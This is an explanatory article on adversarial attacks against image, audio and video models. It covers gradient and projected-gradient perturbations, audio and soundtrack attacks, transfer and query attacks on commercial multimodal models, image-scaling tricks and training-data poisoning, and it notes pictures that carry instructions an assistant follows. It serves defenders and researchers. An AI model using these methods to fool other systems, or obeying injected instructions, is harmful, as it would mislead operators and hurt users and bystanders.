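# Why adversarial vulnerability matters for AI systems that take in outside images, audio and video

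## How outside images, audio and video reach a model, and who controls them

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give wrong or attacker-chosen outputs on inputs designed to cause them. It affects every common kind of model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists attacks on image, audio and video models alongside those on text. The problem would be much smaller if operators made all their own inputs, but mostly they don't. A social network screens its members' uploads, a bank's app compares a customer's selfie with a passport photo, a car's camera films whatever stands beside the road, and an assistant opens a web page full of pictures its user has never seen. All of these inputs are external media, meaning images, audio or video that reach a system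 from someone other than its operator. Whoever supplies them has some influence over what the system does.

### Media as numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. A high-definition picture, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, contains about 6.2 million numbers. Digital audio is a series of samples, which are readings of the sound wave at fixed intervals. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 samples per second. Video is a sequence of still pictures (frames), often 25 or 30 per second, plus a soundtrack. Nearly all files store this material in a compressed format such as JPEG, MP3 or MP4, and a decoder has to turn the file back into pixel values or audio samples before a model can use it.

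People do not notice when one pixel's red value changes from 140 to 142, but the model uses the exact value in its calculations. An attacker can use that difference to build a perturbation, a change added to an input to make the model go wrong, and can often compute an effective one instead of guessing. Images make this easier, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because pixel values behave like a continuous quantity and an attacker can change them by tiny amounts. Text does not allow such small changes because words are discrete.

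### From upload to action

The model is one stage in a pipeline, which runs from capture or upload, through decoding, resizing or sampling, and the model itself, to the final decision or action. On a hypothetical video-sharing service, for example, anyone with an account can post. A member uploads a ten-minute high-definition video at 30 frames a second, and the decoder turns the file into 18,000 frames and a soundtrack. Running a large model on every frame would cost too much, so the service samples one frame per second and shrinks each of the resulting 600 frames to 512 by 288 pixels. A speech-recognition model transcribes the soundtrack. The service then sends the frames, the transcript and its rules on what members may post to a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input. This model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools, which here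 let it remove posts, lock accounts and send email.

The decoded video contains about 112 billion colour values, but the multimodal model receives about 265 million, or one for every 420. The model therefore assesses the post using rather different material from what a viewer sees, and the uploader, who has the original, can exploit the difference.

Vulnerabilities also arise where one stage passes its output to another. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on a security review in which they had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities they found often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not fix them. Models frequently acted on other models' outputs, so when an early one let an invalid input through, the later ones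 had to work on data outside the range they could handle. In the video service, the multimodal model receives the speech recogniser's transcript and has no independent way to detect a sentence that nobody spoke. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, add that every extra type of input brings its own weaknesses, and that signals which look harmless separately can trigger harmful behaviour once the model combines them. A video containing such signals could pass separate checks on its frames and transcript.

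### Three routes in

In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data from a party the operator does not control enters the system. Outside images, audio and video cross it when someone uploads them, the system fetches them, or a sensor captures them. An attacker's position differs a good deal among these three routes.

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel and sample, the compression format, the length and the order of the frames. The attacker can also send as many versions as the service allows, and learns something from each one. On the video service, the attacker learns whether the post stayed up, how long the decision took and perhaps which rule it broke. Other services return a label or a confidence score, which is even more useful. The harm falls largely on others, such as viewers who see material that the filter should have stopped, or a person whose face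 or voice someone imitates to pass an identity check. The operator is also harmed, because it has to clean up afterward and loses trust.

But the user who submits a file need not be the attacker, since people forward clips and paste screenshots that strangers made. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a picture from a group chat passes an untrusted file to the model in good faith, and is then the most likely victim. The attacker fully controls the pixels but may never see the assistant's answer. That makes the attack harder to refine, though the attacker can test it on a private account first.

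When a system fetches material itself, the user chooses that material less directly. A search assistant opens pages, a browsing agent loads a social media feed, and a messaging app pulls in a thumbnail for a link. The attacker may control the whole site or only a post, advertisement or comment on someone else's. Places to plant material are fairly common. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They were studying planted text, however, and not every comment form accepts images. The attacker usually cannot control whether or when a system will visit.

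A site's owner, unlike someone who only posts there, can send one picture to people and another to machines, and can read the server's logs. For *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues bought lapsed domains that had once hosted pictures listed in public datasets, and recorded the requests that arrived. A single browser signature accounted for 77% of the traffic, and it is hard-coded in img2dataset, a popular open-source download tool. An attacker with such a log can identify the software making the requests and study how it handles images. When an AI assistant fetches the picture, the person harmed is usually its user, because the picture can contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them.

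When a model's input comes from a camera or microphone, the attacker can't set the pixel or sample values directly and has to change the scene instead, for example with a sticker on a road sign, patterned spectacle frames, a light projected onto the road or a sound from a loudspeaker. Distance, angle, lighting and background noise all affect the signal before the sensor records it. Evtimov and colleagues judged the extra work for the attacker to be large, because projections need particular conditions or expensive equipment and adversarial stickers need detailed knowledge of the model, whereas a person with direct access to the pixels can simply replace the image. The attacker can observe how the device behaves and, if it is a consumer product, can buy one and practise at home. The victims are often people who never chose to use the system, such as pedestrians or a passer-by whom a camera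 mistakes for somebody else. People can also carry an attack unknowingly, as when a family plays an online video aloud and exposes every voice assistant in the room to its soundtrack.

### Stating who the attacker is

Because of these differences, a claim that a system is secure or insecure means little without a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by what the attacker damages. On the video service, an integrity attack gets a forbidden clip approved or a permitted one removed; an availability attack fills the queue with files that take very long to process; and a privacy attack gets the email tool to send out another member's details. For generative models, they add misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the developer's restrictions on the model.

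Attacks also differ in timing. Evasion changes the input to a model that is already trained, while poisoning plants material in data that someone will use to train a model. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output.

Many researchers define adversarial examples narrowly. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as similar to some original sample, and much of the literature requires that a person could not tell the two apart. This definition leaves out too much for external media. Evtimov and colleagues argued that the attackers who matter in deployed systems mostly cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and do not have to keep changes tiny even when they can. In their experience, cruder attacks were more probable and just as hard to defend against. Their first point fits cameras better than uploads, where precise changes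 are easy to make. The second applies everywhere, because a spammer does not care whether a picture looks odd as long as it gets through.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know them and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and present white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. This is generally sound, except when a service runs a model whose parameters are public. Anyone who works out which model it is can then attack it with white-box knowledge,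 a risk that operators can easily overlook.

### Why average accuracy says little

All models make mistakes, and operators are used to them. Suppose a moderation model is right on 99.9% of a large test set. If honest uploads resemble the test set, the model will misclassify about one in a thousand, more or less at random, and an appeals desk can handle those errors.

Accuracy is an average over ordinary traffic, but attackers choose what they upload. Their chances of success depend on whether any input they can produce makes the model fail in a way that is useful to them, and on how long it takes to find one. A model can score 99.9% on ordinary pictures while failing on a perturbed copy of nearly every one, because the test set didn't include the perturbed copies. Once an attacker finds a file that works, it will usually keep working until the operator changes something, even from another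 account or for someone who buys it, so the error rate on uploads of that file is close to 100%.

Weak attacks are also worth trying if the attacker can repeat them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance will be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal and lower if the same obstacle keeps blocking the attack. Repeated attempts were normal in the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, because attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model's parameters.

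This finding helps the defender, because a failure somewhere in A does no damage until someone looks for it, and looking takes effort, leaves traces and may not be worth the reward. Evtimov and colleagues therefore aim to make attacks harder and less worthwhile, and do not expect to remove every weakness. They also point out that an operator who notices strange inputs to a machine learning system often cannot tell an attack from a new but genuine kind of content.

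### Media kept for training

When an operator keeps outside media to train later models, attackers gain a second route, because they can plant material before those models exist. Carlini and colleagues worked out how an outsider could do this to public image datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, so whoever buys a domain controls what later users download from it. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images, cost less than $60 a year. To measure the effect, they swapped 1,000 images in a private copy, choosing pictures on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a targeted picture 60% of the time, although the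 swapped images made up only 0.00025% of the data and the captions were unchanged. They found no sign that anyone had already done this, and six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted the check they recommended, a published fingerprint for each file that exposes a swapped picture. Later work on text suggests that adding more clean training data offers little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make any of the language models they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Deliberately faulty text now reaches training sets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found output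 from tools that opponents of AI run against web crawlers in 564 Common Crawl documents and in one page of FineWeb, a released training dataset. They did not show that it had changed any model's behaviour.

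## How an attacker finds a change that alters the model's output

Anyone who has a copy of a model can calculate which changes to a picture or recording will mislead it. Two research groups showed this in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, altered handwritten digits and the measured features of malicious PDF files step by step, each time choosing the change that moved the classifier's score fastest, until the classifier put them in the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, took networks that were good at recognising photographs and made them mislabel altered copies that looked identical to the originals. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target model.

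An attacker finds the change by adapting a calculation from ordinary training. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is wrong and low when it is right. The software computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each of the model's parameters, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the loss, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The software is free because everyone who trains a neural network uses it.

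### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an explanation that needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each value by at most epsilon, here 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and hard to see.

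The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all the changes push the score the same way, so together they add about 47. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.12. The aligned changes have 388 times the effect, which is the square root of the number of values (150,528). So a model can work well on grainy images from a cheap camera and still fail on a calculated pattern that is no stronger than the grain.

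Unlike this model, neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common ones are close to linear for small changes to the input, because designers choose components that are easy to train. In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

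This argument is incomplete, because a shift of 47 is large only if ordinary pictures produce much smaller scores. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that those scores also grow with the number of pixels. It argues that a classifier is vulnerable when the boundary between two classes lies close to the training pictures, tilted along directions in which those pictures hardly vary. Only some linear classifiers have such a boundary. The arithmetic explains why calculated changes do so much more than random ones of the same size, but it doesn't establish that every model with many inputs must be fragile.

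### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL, has one number per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε (epsilon) makes the largest allowed change to every pixel value. The attacker then clips any result outside the valid range to the nearest limit. The attack takes about as much computing as one training step on one picture.

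A single step assumes that the gradient at the original picture still holds at the edge of the allowed range, which is often false. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. Take a pixel value of 140 with an ε of 8 and an α of 2, all on the 0 to 255 scale. Four upward steps bring it to 148. A fifth would bring it to 150, so the projection sets it back to 148. If the gradient changes sign, the value starts to fall. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this attack a standard test. Madry and colleagues started from a random point within the allowed range and repeated the attack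 from several such points, in case one of them didn't lead to a successful change.

These formulas describe an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer is enough. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the label they want and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has only one useful target, "permitted". Against an image classifier with no defences, projected gradient descent succeeds on nearly every picture at an epsilon of 8/255. Training the model on such examples makes the attack harder, but it reduces accuracy and requires more computing.

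### What the model has learned

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the patterns, which the linear argument does not identify, are real regularities in the data that people do not notice. A model can improve its accuracy by using anything that predicts the label, including faint textures that are no use to a human viewer. An attacker can change those textures without altering the visible shape.

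Researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help a model recognise real pictures. They perturbed each training picture until an existing model assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained only on this set classified 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a harder version, they perturbed each picture towards the next class in the list and labelled it as that class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still classified 44% correctly. It can only have learned to do this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that help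 to recognise real pictures.

This may not hold for all adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one model but did not carry over to others. New models trained on the perturbed images with the attacker's labels learned nothing useful about normal images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that such predictive patterns exist, and accepted that some adversarial examples could exploit a single model's flaws. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) then found that the patterns were of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, which suggests that the patterns depend a good deal on how classifiers learn.

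Attackers seem able to exploit both a model's own quirks and patterns it shares with other models. An attacker who has the target's parameters can use either. An attacker without them needs the shared patterns. The operator cannot remove those by fixing its own model's quirks, because the model uses the shared patterns to get ordinary pictures right.

### Speech

A speech recogniser outputs a sentence, so the attacker's target is more complicated than a class label. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that splits each second of a recording into 50 frames and gives a probability for every letter in each frame. Many frame-by-frame sequences of letters spell the same sentence, because a speaker can stretch or shorten any sound. The training loss for such systems adds up the probabilities of all these sequences, so Carlini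 and Wagner could adjust the sound they added to lower the loss for a chosen sentence without deciding where each letter should fall. Each time the recogniser produced the sentence, they lowered the limit on the added sound's loudness and continued.

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" describes an attack that alters a recording so that a speech recogniser outputs a sentence the attacker chose. It was tested on 100 recordings, with ten wrong transcriptions for each, and succeeded every time. On average the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its peaks were less than 3% as high. The paper compares this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The recogniser could output at most 50 characters per second, which limited the length of the hidden sentence. The attack could also hide speech in music, or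 make the recogniser transcribe speech as silence.

One example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card, which is not long for an attacker with a definite purpose. The bigger restrictions were that the attacker had to know the model fully and give it the audio file directly. The examples stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone, although later researchers made some that survive this.

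### Video with a soundtrack

Carlini and Wagner computed a new perturbation for each recording. An attacker who uploads many clips would prefer a single perturbation that works on all of them. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed one ten-second sound to add to any video's soundtrack, and repeated it for longer videos. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, an open model that answers questions about a video using its pictures and sound. They had access to the model's parameters and did not change the pictures or the question.

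Hussain and colleagues made the sound from a recording of bells, adjusting its 160,000 samples by projected gradient descent over training clips from AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of everyday scenes. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They tried six losses, each aimed at a different stage of the model. The most obvious one, lowering the probability of the correct answer, flipped only 10% of the correct answers. Another targeted the audio encoder, the component that turns sound into lists of numbers for the language model. It pushed the encoder's output for the altered sound away from its output for the original, regardless of the answer, and flipped 89%. All six losses together flipped 96%, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, even though it could still use the video.

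The comparison among losses is less clear because it holds the amount of computing fixed. For the answer-based loss, repeated updates on a small sample mattered more than a variety of clips. It reached 87% with 372,000 updates on 1,000 clips, but 2% with 200,000 updates spread over 20,000 clips.

For the combined attack, Hussain and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 decibels, which means that the added sound had about four times the energy of the original. For the encoder attack, it had about one and a half times the energy. They describe some of their attacks as low in perceptual distortion, based on a similarity measure borrowed from image research, but a listener could hardly miss an added sound that strong. Loudness doesn't explain the result, though, because the sound from the answer-based loss was louder still, with about 14 times the original's energy, and flipped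 only 10% of the answers.

The 96% success rate also depends on the type of video. On questions about musical performances, the same sound succeeded 14% of the time. When Hussain and colleagues played the answer-based sound to two other models, it flipped under 5% of their correct answers. This was a weak test because the sound had little effect even on the model it was designed to attack. But they also found that the encoder attack disturbed other models' encoders less than the one they had computed it on. The confidence scores may be more worrying for an operator whose model is public. They averaged 0.93 on normal inputs and 0.85 on successful attacks, which is too close for a simple alarm to tell the two apart.

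There is little evidence on audio and video in general. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses. Of these, 58 involved images or video, nine involved audio, and only four dealt specifically with video.

### When the target writes text

A multimodal model that writes freely has no fixed list of answers. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the picture, the user's question and the text so far. To get a sentence made of tokens t₁ to tₘ, the attacker minimises

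L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁, picture, question)

which is low when the model is likely to write the whole sentence. The gradient passes back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, and the steps are the same as before. Jain and colleagues give two further versions. An attacker can push the output away from the true answer without choosing a replacement, or raise the probability that the output contains forbidden material of any wording.

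Making a model produce an exact sentence is hard. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence appears only 12% of the time. Attackers often need only the general meaning, and they may not have to optimise for every output they want. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Ashwinee Panda and colleagues optimised the pixels of a panda photograph to make three open models more likely to produce a few kinds of derogatory text. With that picture in the conversation, the models also became more likely to answer harmful requests that the optimisation had not covered, including questions about murder.

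Another difficulty is that the attacker usually cannot see the user's question in advance. The attacker can optimize the change using the total loss over many likely questions. Alternatively, the attacker can ignore the text and target the image encoder, changing the picture until the encoder's output resembles its output for a different picture. If the two outputs are close enough, the language model describes the second picture however the question is worded.

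Success is also harder to judge when the model writes a description, because two correct descriptions of a video can share hardly any words. Researchers often use another language model to compare them. When Hussain and colleagues did this with descriptions of home videos, their combined attack scored 59%. Their weakest attack scored 42%, compared with 15% on the multiple-choice questions, though some of that difference may come from ordinary variation in the descriptions or the grading.

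### Attacking through another model

Operators of commercial models mostly keep the parameters secret. An attacker can still use a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and sending the result to the target. This requires no earlier queries to the target, so its operator sees nothing until the finished file arrives. Published success rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, and they mean little without the conditions under which they were measured.

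In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier experiments had unrealistically given the attacker a surrogate model with the same training data and list of classes as the target. They describe a hospital whose model estimates pain from patients' faces. A patient who wants drugs has a reason to fool the model but can't query it, doesn't have its training pictures, doesn't know which grades of pain it distinguishes, and would get only one try.

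To imitate this situation, Richards and colleagues trained pairs of models on standard image collections, with varying overlap in pictures and classes. They ran projected gradient descent on one model, the surrogate, and tested the resulting images on the other, the target. More overlap did not reliably make the attacks more successful. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the target's accuracy fell by 35% when the models shared half their classes and 75% of the pictures in those classes, a larger fall than for any neighbouring combination. On CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes, attacks did better on average when the models had fewer classes in common. Results also varied more from run to run when few classes overlapped, so an attacker with a single attempt could be less sure of the outcome. Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by hiding random classes from the surrogate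 during the attack, so that the perturbation could not depend on any one of them.

Four years later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90% against several commercial multimodal models. Their attack, M-Attack, starts with a source picture and a target picture. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the source, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the pixels so that the surrogate encoders' output for the crop moves closer to their output for the target. No pixel value may change by more than the chosen epsilon. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a family of open models that learn to match pictures with captions. The cropping is essential. When the researchers matched the whole source to the whole target instead, the surrogates' outputs for the two pictures became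 most similar, but the attack did worst on commercial models because the perturbation was fitted too closely to the surrogates. Using one surrogate instead of three also cut success considerably.

They tested 100 pictures, and the results depended heavily on the target and on epsilon, given here on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Epsilon | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
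| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At an epsilon of 16, they also reached 95% on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The reasoning gave no visible protection, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because it happens in text, after similar vision components have already processed the picture.

The choice of surrogate probably helps explain why these figures are so much higher than the 35%. Richards and colleagues gave their attacker a modest model with an incomplete list of classes, whereas CLIP has learned from a huge number of captioned web pictures and recognises much the same objects as a commercial model does. Cropping and the use of several surrogates also help. The size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference, because Richards and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3, nearly five times as much as 16/255 if pixel values run from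 0 to 1.

The definition of success also differs. Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe pictures, then asked a language model to score how similar the description of the altered picture was to that of the target picture. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success, which is a low threshold. They also listed several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and on GPT-4o the description matched all of them in only 13% of cases. A loose match may be enough for an attacker who wants the model to miss what is really in a picture, but one who needs a specific false description should expect to fail more often than the headline success rate suggests.

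The success rate of transfer attacks depends on the system being attacked, so neither 35% nor 95% applies in general. The first experiment is the better guide for an operator that keeps its labels and data private and uses a specialised model, while the second is the better guide for one that sends users' pictures to a general-purpose commercial model. Transfer attacks still work on newer models.

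*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents a successor called M-Attack-V2. The paper reports success rates of 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Earlier attacks succeeded at most 45% of the time on the two GPT models.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also reports that the strongest earlier attacks already reached 85% to 87% on that model, so the improved method explains only part of the difference from the 29% on Claude 3.5. The most resistant of the three models in the 2025 test therefore has a successor that is among the easiest to fool, so operators can't assume that a model's resistance will survive its next update.

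Other results from 2026 vary just as widely. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both a picture and its caption and asked models whether the two matched. One older attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time on their GPT-5 counterparts, so a newer generation can also be harder to fool. Success also depends on the test pictures. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), the same targeted attack on open models succeeded 63% of the time on one collection and 30% on another.

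Research still attributes failed transfer to overfitting. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes this to matching only the output of the surrogate's final layer, and reports higher average success across 24 models with a method that avoids it. The attacks also work through the interfaces that ordinary customers use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows current ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings, after the pictures were uploaded through a browser. These are selected examples and give no success rate, but they show that the normal upload process did not destroy the perturbations.

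### Learning from the target's answers

In a query attack, the attacker submits a file to the target itself, looks at the answer, changes the file and submits it again. The number of submissions needed depends mainly on how much each answer reveals.

Some services return scores, such as "violence: 0.83". The attacker can then estimate the gradient by measurement. Testing each of 150,528 values separately, once slightly raised and once slightly lowered, would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. It is much cheaper to change all the values at once in a random direction u and compare the scores f on either side:

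g ≈ (1/2σN) Σᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here σ is a small distance and N is the number of random directions. Directions that raise the score get positive weights and those that lower it get negative weights, so the weighted average points roughly toward higher scores. The attacker uses g in place of the real gradient. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this method to make a 1,000-class classifier choose a specified wrong class in 99% of cases, with a median of 11,550 queries.

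An attacker needs far fewer queries if any wrong answer will do. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) changes random square patches of the image by the maximum allowed amount (epsilon) and keeps each change that helps, without estimating gradients. It needed 73 queries on average against one widely used image classifier.

Many services return only a decision, such as whether a post stays up or comes down. The attacker can then start from a picture that already gets the desired decision and move it towards the picture they want to submit. By repeatedly halving the distance, they can locate the point where the decision changes to within about a thousandth of the original distance in ten queries. From there the attacker tries small random changes to learn which way the boundary runs, follows it to a point closer to the picture they want to submit, and repeats. Ilyas and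 colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries for their targeted attack when the classifier returned only its top label, and succeeded in 90% of cases. Later methods, such as HopSkipJump by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), reduced label-only attacks to thousands or tens of thousands of queries, at least when the attacker accepts any wrong label.

At one query per second, 11,550 queries take a little over three hours and 2.7 million take a month. On the video service described earlier, every query is a post from an account, so the operator can look for long runs of nearly identical uploads. Hiding the scores therefore makes this kind of attack much slower and easier to detect, though it does nothing to stop transfer attacks.

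Attackers can also combine the two methods. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used a commercial service's answers to train their own surrogate model for recognising handwritten digits. The service then misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples they computed on the surrogate. An attacker can also start with transfer examples and use queries only for the ones that fail. A spammer with plenty of different pictures may not bother with the queries, because at a 60% success rate a handful of uploads would almost certainly get one through.

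## Attacks on decoding, resizing and sampling

An attacker can exploit weaknesses in the software that prepares a model's input instead of attacking the model itself. Shrinking a picture or skipping frames of a video can hide material from the model, or show it something that viewers did not notice. A malformed file can also overload the server or let an attacker take it over before the model runs.

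### Shrinking a picture

Older image models mostly accept pictures of only one size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) listed nine popular models with a fixed input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Software has to shrink larger pictures before the model receives them. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies pixels from a regular grid and ignores the rest. When it shrinks a picture from 2,240 pixels square to 224, it copies one pixel from every block of 100, so the model receives 50,176 of about 5 million pixels. An attacker can use that 1% to store a picture of something else. People looking at the full-size picture see the other 99%, perhaps with a faint scatter of odd dots, while the model receives only the hidden picture.

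Other methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the pixels in a small window. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to the width of this window compared with the shrinking factor. If the window is σ pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most σ²/β²:

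| Method | Window width | Shrinking by 4 | Shrinking by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 16% |

If the resizing algorithm uses 100% of an image's pixels, the attacker has to alter the whole image, and the hidden picture shows through before resizing. But the attacker also chooses the size of the upload, and a larger image lowers the percentage of pixels used.

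To calculate the attack picture, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

|scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

S is the picture the attacker wants people to see, and T is the small picture the attacker wants the model to receive. Shrinking an image consists of multiplying and adding, so finding the attack image is a standard optimisation problem that doesn't involve the model. The same file therefore works against any model that uses the same resizing step. Training a model to resist perturbations doesn't help, because the model receives an ordinary picture of the wrong thing.

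The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size. Since most software uses one of a few libraries, Xiao and colleagues could find both by trying the likely combinations. They fooled commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu's service labelled a picture of a sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The attack depends on exact control of individual pixels, so it suits uploaded files and web pictures much better than camera input.

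Quiring and colleagues also showed attack pictures to 36 people. When the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, and the shrinking factor was above five, people missed most of the hidden pictures. With the bilinear and bicubic methods in a third library, Pillow, they always spotted the hidden picture. Pillow widens its window in proportion to the shrinking factor, so every pixel affects the result and the attacker has to change too many of them to escape notice. This protects a content filter less, because the classifier usually recognised the hidden picture even with Pillow, and someone posting forbidden material may not mind if a harmless picture shows faintly through it.

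The repairs are fairly simple. Area scaling gives every pixel equal weight, so the attacker can no longer control the result, although faint traces of the attack remain and sometimes cause an error other than the intended one. The operator can instead replace each pixel that the scaler is about to read with the median of nearby pixels that it will not read. An attacker then has to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood, which people notice, but the extra computing grows with the square of the shrinking factor. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) added methods that reliably detect the replacement of a whole picture, even when the attacker knows about them. Scaling attacks are much easier to defend against than gradient attacks, because a scaling method is simple enough to analyse completely. At the time of the first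 repairs, TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, as saying that nobody had reported a real attack.

### Hidden text in commercial assistants

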